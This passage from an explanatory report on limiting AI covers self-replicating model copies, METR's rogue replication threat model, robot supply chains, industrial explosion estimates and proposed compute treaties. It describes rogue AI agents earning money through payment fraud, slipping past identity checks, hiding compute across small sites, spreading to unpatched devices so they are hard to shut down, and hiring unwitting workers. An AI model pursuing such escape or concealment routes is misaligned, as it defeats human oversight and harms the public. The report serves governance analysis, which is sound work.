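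Several specialists in the Live Science article see criminals as the nearer danger. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, calls the Palisade experiment a series of fairly standard break-in tasks and expects criminals to use such agents to speed up attacks they already carry out. Criminals would not need self-replication for this. Running a model on one rented computer and attacking many victims from there is simpler than installing 119 gigabytes of weights on each victim's machine.

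### What would limit a self-copying population?

The world's chips limit a self-replicating population as they limit any other, and the larger the model, the fewer machines can run it:

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18 H100s | $45–72 an hour to rent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $5–8 an hour to rent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 an hour to rent |
| Gemma 4 26B | 15 cheap television boxes | $825 to buy |

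The last row comes from another part of Anthropic's study, in which the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A 10,000-token task would take about seven hours at that speed, compared with a little over three minutes at 50 tokens a second.

Criminals have already hijacked such devices. A network called Kimwolf infected more than 2 million at its peak, mostly television boxes and routers. According to 华尔街见闻, that many devices could run 133,000 copies of the model. The number of copies is a poor measure of what they could do, because together they would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, out of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2026.

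An AI that copied itself between small devices would be very hard to remove, because there would be no central machine to switch off and many of the devices never receive security updates. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". The copies would spread slowly, though, taking days to double in number.

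A population of AI copies would have to pay for faster hardware or steal it. Renting one A100 costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so a thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each running on its own A100, would together need to earn $9 million to $18 million a year. Stolen computing is free, but the owner can take it back at any time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) whether AI agents could earn enough to keep running without human control, and found no decisive barrier. If the agents captured 5% of the money stolen through fraudulent emails that trick companies into making payments, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought the agents could probably get around basic identity checks and hide most of their computers by spreading them across many small sites.

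At the rental prices above, $200 million a year would rent 11,000 to 23,000 A100s. That is less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, but enough to run tens of thousands of instances, because one chip can handle several conversations at once. METR was still unsure whether such agents would become an important threat, because many steps would have to succeed. The weights would have to leave the developer's control, and the agents would have to earn money, acquire chips and avoid being shut down.

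Some of these steps have become easier since 2024. When an open-weight model can replicate, no one has to steal its weights, and tests by Palisade and Anthropic show that models can now set up copies on new machines. Neither group required its agents to earn money to keep running, pass identity checks or stay hidden for months, so METR's conclusions about money and concealment still rest mostly on reasoning and expert opinion.

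Controls on chips would make large-scale replication harder. A data centre that ran only approved models would be useless to a rogue copy unless the copy could defeat the controls, and inspectors who track chips might notice an unexplained buyer. These measures would do little to stop small models from replicating on household devices. Several proposed agreements would ban self-replicating AI, but a ban can bind only the people who build or release such systems.

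### Last resorts

If copies of a dangerous AI system spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to remove them. In a 2025 review for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered three drastic options and concluded that existing tools might not be effective against such a system.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids. Covering the whole world would take many explosions, and another nuclear power could mistake them for the start of a war. Hospitals and water supplies would fail along with the computers, and some shielded machines might survive.

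Shutting down the global internet would stop copies of an AI system from reaching new machines or coordinating with each other. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and can route traffic around failures, so many governments and companies would have to act together to shut it down. The shutdown would also halt payments, trade and much of the emergency response. Copies already installed could keep running offline and start spreading again once the internet came back.

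The third option is to release other software that hunts the rogue copies or competes with them for computing power. This would do less immediate damage than the other two. But the software would have to be at least as good as the rogue system at getting into computers and staying there, and its makers could lose control of it too.

Governments that already knew where the large clusters were could first try a less destructive step, cutting their power. This would work only if the countries hosting the clusters cooperated, and everyone else would lose the use of them too. It would leave a model as large as Kimi K3 with very few places to run. Small models could continue on scattered servers and home devices, where defenders would have to remove them one machine at a time.

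## Can limits on robots and machines limit what AI does in the physical world?

Copying itself onto more computers doesn't enable an AI system to move physical objects. In Palisade's tests, setting up a new copy of a model took 30 to 60 minutes. A robot takes much longer because somebody has to make its motors, gears and frame, assemble them and ship the robot to where it will work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, point out that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, while even a perfect design for a humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Governments could therefore limit machines separately from the AI systems that control them.

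### How many robots are there?

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its *Press Releases* (2026). The total grew by 9%, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. By comparison, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, many for moving goods.

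Humanoid robots are much rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide counts for the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000, but also reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total. The research firm TrendForce expects China's share of 2026 production to be only about 70% (*Humanoid Robots Part 2*, 2026).

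The lower counts fit better with Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 shipments in China for all of 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). At that scale, Nvidia alone makes roughly a hundred AI chips for every humanoid robot.

These robots also can't do much yet. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that researches China. The robots struggle with jobs such as connecting cables, and many of those in impressive videos are following a script or a human operator.

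### Are there bottlenecks like those in chipmaking?

The most expensive parts of a humanoid are its actuators, the units that move its joints. Each combines a motor with gears or screws, bearings and sensors. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells market reports, puts actuators at 40–60% of the cost of parts. A few countries make most of the components:

| Component | Main producers |
|---|---|
| Permanent magnets for motors | China, 90% of capacity |
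| Precision bearings | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Position sensors | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% |
| Special ball screws, which turn rotation into straight movement | One German and two Japanese companies, 90% of supply |
| Precision gears | Japan leads, but China is catching up |

McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* gives the figures for magnets, bearings and sensors, and MERICS gives the figure for ball screws. Robot batteries come from the same supply chains as electric car batteries, which gives China another advantage.

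Controlling magnets looks like the best way to limit robot production, because China could restrict most of the supply by itself. But many robot parts are similar to those in electric cars, so a government that restricted them could also hurt its car industry. Production of some parts can also grow quickly. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*). A million joints would be enough for about 33,000 humanoids if each needs 30.

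Robots also need computers, and Chinese manufacturers depend heavily on Nvidia for them. MERICS notes that American export controls have not focused on the small Nvidia modules that go inside robots, though this could change as the modules become more powerful.

### How California took driverless cars off its freeways

Governments already restrict what some AI-controlled machines may do. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running its driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and no cars collided.

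The department could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports. The restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The ban is also easy to enforce, without inspectors having to examine chips or model weights. One known company runs the whole fleet and would risk the rest of its business by disobeying. Anyone on a freeway can see a Waymo car, and another driver filmed the one trying to pass the police. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the order didn't apply.

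This kind of control works less well for machines on private land. Passing drivers can't film a robot inside a closed warehouse, and its owner may not need a permit to use it. Licences also work only if the owner can be fined or shut down, so they would do little to stop a government that wanted to break its own rules.

### National rules on robots

The closest national equivalent is an American rule on imports. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, to its list of equipment that threatens national security, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Most electronic devices need the commission's approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

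The rule covers networked robots that weigh more than about two kilograms and can navigate on their own, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. Fixed industrial robots are exempt, and previously approved models can stay on sale. Manufacturers can also apply for an exemption.

Like California's permits, this rule relies on an official approval that a known company must obtain for a physical product. But it restricts where robots come from without limiting their number, so an American factory could build a million humanoids without breaking it, provided enough of the parts were American. TrendForce sees the rule partly as an effort to help the American robotics industry, so the rule could eventually lead to more robots.

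Nobody appears to have seriously proposed capping the number of robots that a country, or the world, may build. Governments are mostly trying to increase production. China wants to double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030, and some of its provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. Nobody has tested a cap on robots, so any judgement about how well one would work has to rest on comparisons with chips and cars.

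### Machines that build machines

Limits on robots would be much harder to maintain if robots could build more robots without human workers. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle reproduce itself. His design had a constructor that could build any machine from a written description, a copier that could duplicate the description, and a controller that ran them in the right order. When the machine received a description of itself, the constructor built a new machine and the copier gave it a copy of the description, so the new machine could do the same. The description served both as instructions and as something to copy, so it didn't have to contain a description of itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. But von Neumann assumed that the machine had a supply of finished parts.

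To copy themselves, real robots would have to make the parts too. Davidson and Hadshar therefore imagine a network of automated mines, power stations and factories that together produce all of the network's components, rather than expecting any single robot to copy itself. They call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and describe three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally extremely small machines build things from individual atoms.

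They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other method assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, producing $240,000 of value a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to around a year.

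Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure with better data. Binder used government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other, and von Neumann's method for finding how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

| Estimate | Time to double | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, at first | About a year, perhaps a few | Today's machines, run by AI as capable as the best workers |
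| Binder, fastest growth | About a year, or under two with construction delays | Full automation, American production methods of 2017, all output reinvested |
| Binder, slower growth | 20 months | The same, but with half of output reinvested |
| Davidson and Hadshar, eventually | Days or weeks | Robots keep getting cheaper to make as production grows a billionfold |

The last estimate is by far the weakest. It extends trends from other industries far beyond the range in which they have been observed, and its main supporting evidence is that fruit flies and rats can multiply this fast. The one-year estimates are better grounded, but they all assume AI that can do nearly any human job, including controlling a robot skilfully. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's analysis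 shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder also expects such growth to start slowly, with the economy's total output taking several years to double for the first time, because the world has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Chips might slow it further. A reader of Binder's longer article, *The AI industrial explosion*, argues that doubling the production of advanced chips every year may be too hard. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but hasn't studied it in detail. If the reader is right, a limit on chip production would also limit robots.

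Suppose the world starts with 100,000 capable humanoid robots and their number doubles in a year. If it kept doubling every year, there would be about 800 million after 13 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three, there would be only 800,000 robots after three years, but 800 million in less than six. A government that waited until robots were common would have little time left to act.

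Self-replicating robots hidden in violation of a limit could also multiply, unlike smuggled chips. If a country secretly kept 1% of the world's robots and they doubled every year, it would have as many as the capped world total in less than seven years. The country would have trouble hiding the mines, power stations and factories this required, so other governments would probably notice, but they might be unable to stop it.

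Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to maintain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. This argument rests on incentives, and governments do sometimes give up profitable technologies. But a ban would have to hold in every country with enough industry to start an automated economy.

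### What could an AI do without robots?

Limits on robots may also miss the easiest ways for an AI system to affect the physical world. It could pay or persuade people to do things for it, or take control of equipment already connected to a network.

Hiring people requires only money and a way to send messages. METR thought rogue AI agents might earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year through fraud. Davidson and Hadshar put an American manual worker's yearly earnings at $40,000, so $200 million would pay 5,000 workers for a year. These workers might not know that their employer was an AI, or what the work was for.

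An AI system that runs a company openly could do far more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise the world's physical output about tenfold without better robots. In their estimate, more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The estimate is rough and assumes that workers would accept cameras and constant instructions. Current AI systems are far less capable than this. Binder compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

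Governments already worry about connected equipment. When the FCC restricted foreign robots, it also restricted foreign power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. Officials feared that an adversary could access the inverters remotely and disrupt the electricity supply. An AI system with the same access could do the same damage without any robots. The rule also still allows approved equipment to be sold.

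Whether a limit on robots helps therefore depends on what the AI system is trying to do:

| Physical action | Does it need robots? | What else could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off power or damaging machinery through its controls | No | Better security, manual controls, disconnection |
| Making a small amount of a dangerous substance | No, if a few people or a laboratory will help | Checks by suppliers and laboratories |
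| Building a factory or data centre | No, while people are willing to do the work | Permits, banks, suppliers and the workers themselves |
| Running mines, power stations and chip factories without human help | Yes, in very large numbers | Limits on chips |
| Expanding industry far beyond what human workers can do | Yes | Limits on chips, energy and land |

The evidence for the upper rows is uneven. People have long attacked equipment through networks, and a skilled AI system could use the same methods. There is much less evidence that an AI system could direct hundreds of people through a long, secret project without any of them becoming suspicious.

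A cap on robots would do little to prevent a single attack, which might need only a few helpers or a stolen password. It would do more to keep AI systems dependent on people. Today's chips, power stations and data centres need human workers to build and repair them, and those workers can refuse, strike or call the police. An AI system that turned against them would soon run short of electricity and spare parts. That protection would weaken as robots became able to do their work.

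## What limits on computing have been proposed, and would they be kept?

The limits on computing that are now law determine which developers must do extra safety work and report on it, but they don't stop anyone from training a model. Researchers have drafted much stricter limits, including a treaty that would forbid even training runs far smaller than those used for today's leading models, but no government has adopted any of them.

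### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. From August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

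California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

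*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) discusses compute as a way for the law to pick out the models that deserve regulators' attention. Such a threshold does not have to be very accurate, because if a harmless model exceeds it, the developer only has to do some extra work. But the threshold may not last. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

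### A treaty to stop larger training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would go much further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its restrictions would remain until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which might take decades.

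| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead. They chose a limit of 10^24 operations because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the methods of 2025, and because it left some margin for better methods. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that.

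Companies could keep running those older models, with as many instances as their chips allowed. The treaty would therefore limit the intelligence of AI systems far more than their number. The only provision that would directly limit the number is one that lets the countries in charge cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. Even this is mainly meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves the treaty.

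Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster faster than 16 H100s in a declared site that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could stay where it was, under the same owner. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor.

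The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would undermine the cap. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways of training general AI, distributed training, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the research that the treaty banned outright. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

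The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. Other countries might join the council later. In an emergency, a technical body could lower the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

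### Why sixteen chips?

Clusters of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the declared sites, so the treaty works only if they are too slow to break the training ban. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The time they need to reach the ban is

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run would take two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. Few people would start a run that long under either estimate.

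The same 16 chips could reach the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in 18 days on the slower assumption or a week on the faster one. Somebody with a small cluster could therefore easily skip the approval that the treaty requires between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would affect more ordinary users and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find, and call the 16-chip limit challenging.

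Distributed training could get around the limit, because 20 such clusters working together efficiently would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days. The treaty forbids this, but nobody would monitor clusters of that size. Better training methods would weaken the limit too. If training became six times as efficient, 16 chips would need ten months to produce a model that would take them five years today.

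### Why do the proposed caps differ so much?

Other proposals set caps from the same level to a thousand times higher. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP two years before the MIRI draft. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would start at 10^27. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" for AI training. They mention 10^25 as an example and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would instead move all frontier development into a single international institution.

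| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safety rules from 10^21 | Nobody may own or use a model above the ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | Frontier development only in one international institution | Outright bans on some kinds of AI |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, reporting from 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Approval before a model can leave secure chips |
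| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22 | Old models allowed on monitored chips |

The caps differ mainly because they have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming more capable at all. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and admits that a cap this high would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He leaves that problem to licensing and the courts. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless.

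A high cap is also easier to introduce. No model had reached 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre proposed that cap in March 2025, so no company would have had to stop anything it was doing. A high cap is also easier to enforce, because only a very large cluster could exceed it in a reasonable time, but it gives less protection as algorithms improve.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, applies to models that are already running. It is meant to stop a single AI system from thinking too fast, so it would not limit how many separate systems a company runs. It is also very loose by current standards. On the assumptions used earlier, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would have needed about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or 1/2,000 of the limit.

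Miotti's treaty has the same training cap as the MIRI draft but is much stricter on existing models, because it bans owning or using any model above the cap. In 2023 the ban would have covered GPT-4 and a few other models. Today it would cover nearly every leading model, including open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released.

Small differences in a limit's wording can matter as much as its numerical threshold. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so hardly any of it would count if the definition were read literally. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

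### Moving computing away from research

A company could also slow AI progress without a cap on training runs, by using less of its computing for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing to make its AI more capable and about a fifth to serve customers. To slow down, it would cut the research share to 20% and raise the share for serving customers to 51%.

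The company would have to log every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it, and what code, data or model it used. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. Capability research would include experimenting with new algorithms, producing training data, training better models, and running models to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability would also count.

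The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had labelled as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these figures in the safety plans they publish under SB 53, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

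Dean and Larsen say this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that with further checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, still far below 66%. The 6% figure comes from their analysis of possible ways to cheat, not from a trial at a real company. They worry most about research on chips outside the company's accounts and research mislabelled as something else.

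A limit on the share also allows more research computing as a company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research computing by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, research computing would return to its old level in 15 months. That would still be far below what it would have been without the limit, but the company would have to keep cutting the share to stop research computing from growing.

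This proposal would also increase the number of AI systems in use, because customers would get more than twice as much computing. The extra computing makes the proposal easier for a company to accept, since the company could earn more from its existing models while it slowed down. But a company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead, and a law could bind only the companies that one government can regulate.

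### Would countries keep an agreement?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement, with penalties for countries that stay out.

Whether the main countries would keep to such limits depends on what their leaders believe. If they think superintelligence would escape anybody's control, they gain nothing by secretly building it, but if they think their own scientists could control it, cheating might win them a decisive military lead. Scher and colleagues hold the first view and expect leaders who understand the danger to share it. But cheating becomes tempting if even one government thinks it could control superintelligence, or suspects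 that a rival thinks so.

Military sites would be especially hard to inspect, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may own many AI chips that they do not want foreigners to see. The MIRI draft would let such sites rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but would leave the weakest checks on the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat. Barnett writes that satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could show whether chips had gone to secret sites.

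The draft's rules on surprise inspections would also let the United States and China each block an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after every member of the Executive Council, on which both sit, had agreed to the inspection. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious. But surprise inspections, the treaty's strongest tool for finding hidden chips, would work mainly against countries without a seat on the council.

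A country could also break the rules openly. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters before leaving, but a government that wanted to win a race would have no reason to wait. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger measures that countries could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

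The draft would let countries use cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes to stop anyone from building superintelligence, though they would normally have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. The other members would agree not to treat a limited attack of this kind as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

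Iran had no nuclear weapons, though, whereas an attack on data centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The threat of force is therefore much more believable against smaller countries than against the two countries the treaty depends on most. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry will also enforce the rules on others. That may be true of sanctions, but war with a nuclear power is a far greater step.

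### What earlier treaties suggest

The best precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. They inspected each other hundreds of times in the first few years, and each shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Countries that deeply distrust each other can therefore agree to intrusive checks on their most important weapons.

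AI chips would be harder to check than missiles, because they are far smaller and more numerous and most belong to private companies. Cheating could also matter more, because a single hidden training run might produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each.

Other treaties have a mixed record. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how several of them ended or failed:

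| Treaty | What happened |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Several countries broke its rules or its spirit, and Japan gave notice to end it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | North Korea left in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Russia's president later admitted to a violation |
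| New START (2010) | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |

These treaties still restrained their members for years, and most countries never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But several failed when a powerful member decided the limits no longer served its interests. An AI treaty might face that pressure sooner, because its members would be giving up a technology with enormous commercial as well as military value.

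The most immediate obstacle is a lack of political will. In the July 2026 version of the draft, Scher and colleagues still write that the will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI therefore proposes to build up to an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then exchange information about their most capable systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing inspection methods together.

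Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Company leaders can easily support a slowdown they don't expect to happen, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real limit.

### Cost, surveillance and concentrated power

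The most obvious objection to limits is that they would delay the benefits of AI. Aguirre accepts that some medical advances would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks people would lose little because companies have barely begun to use the models they already have and could still build narrow systems for science and medicine. He also argues that people can build more powerful AI later if waiting proves to be a mistake, but might not survive building it too soon.

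This argument is strong if the chance of catastrophe is high and a delay would reduce it. It is weaker if the danger is small, because people who die while waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from it later. It also fits Aguirre's cap better than the MIRI draft, which would restrict much more research, possibly for decades. Barnett adds that the losses from stopping will grow as people come to depend on AI and investors put more money into data centres, expecting it to keep improving.

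Another objection is that governments would have to watch people too closely. Aguirre replies that a few large companies make AI chips and that the chips could report how much they compute without revealing anyone's data or models. That may be enough to enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which affects very few organisations.

Under the MIRI draft, a university that wanted to do a training run of 10^23 FLOP would have to show officials its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Governments would also question researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research but see no other way to stop AI capabilities from rising. They compare the rules to those on nuclear weapons research, but AI research has many more peaceful uses, and far more people already know how to do it.

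Limits could also concentrate power. Aguirre concedes that government control over computing would look a lot like nationalisation, but considers it much safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI models. In the MIRI draft, two countries would decide what everyone else may train. Countries that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips.

A ban would also protect the companies that are already ahead. If they could keep running models trained with 10^26 FLOP while newcomers had to stay below 10^24, the newcomers would need years of algorithmic improvements to catch up, and the treaty would restrict that research too. The draft does not require the leading companies to share their models. Under Miotti's treaty, members would have to look for ways to share the benefits of safe AI, but the details are left to later negotiations. Supporters of a ban can reply that unrestricted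 development might concentrate power even more, in whichever company or country built superintelligence first. That argument depends on how likely they think superintelligence is, whereas existing companies would benefit from a ban immediately.

### When should the limits end?

A treaty also needs a way to end, or countries may refuse to join. The MIRI draft has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They also want good protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

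According to Finke, a good condition for relaxing a limit should reflect the real danger, let countries agree on whether it has been met, and leave governments some freedom to change their minds. Evidence that similar conditions have worked before would also help. None of the treaties in the survey includes an exact test for when its purpose has been achieved, so there is no model to copy.

Easily checked conditions for lifting a ban tend to be poor measures of danger. Everyone can tell when a five-year ban expires, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers would have spent the time preparing to move fast afterwards. Counting harmful incidents has the same weakness, because a lack of accidents with old models is weak evidence that new ones are safe. Somebody who wanted the ban to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

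Testing the models themselves may be more informative, but a test that is easy to pass could be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Because nobody yet knows the right conditions for raising the limit, Finke recommends setting them later. Countries would limit training for five years and use that time to set up an organisation that proposes the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice,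 if extraordinary events justified it.

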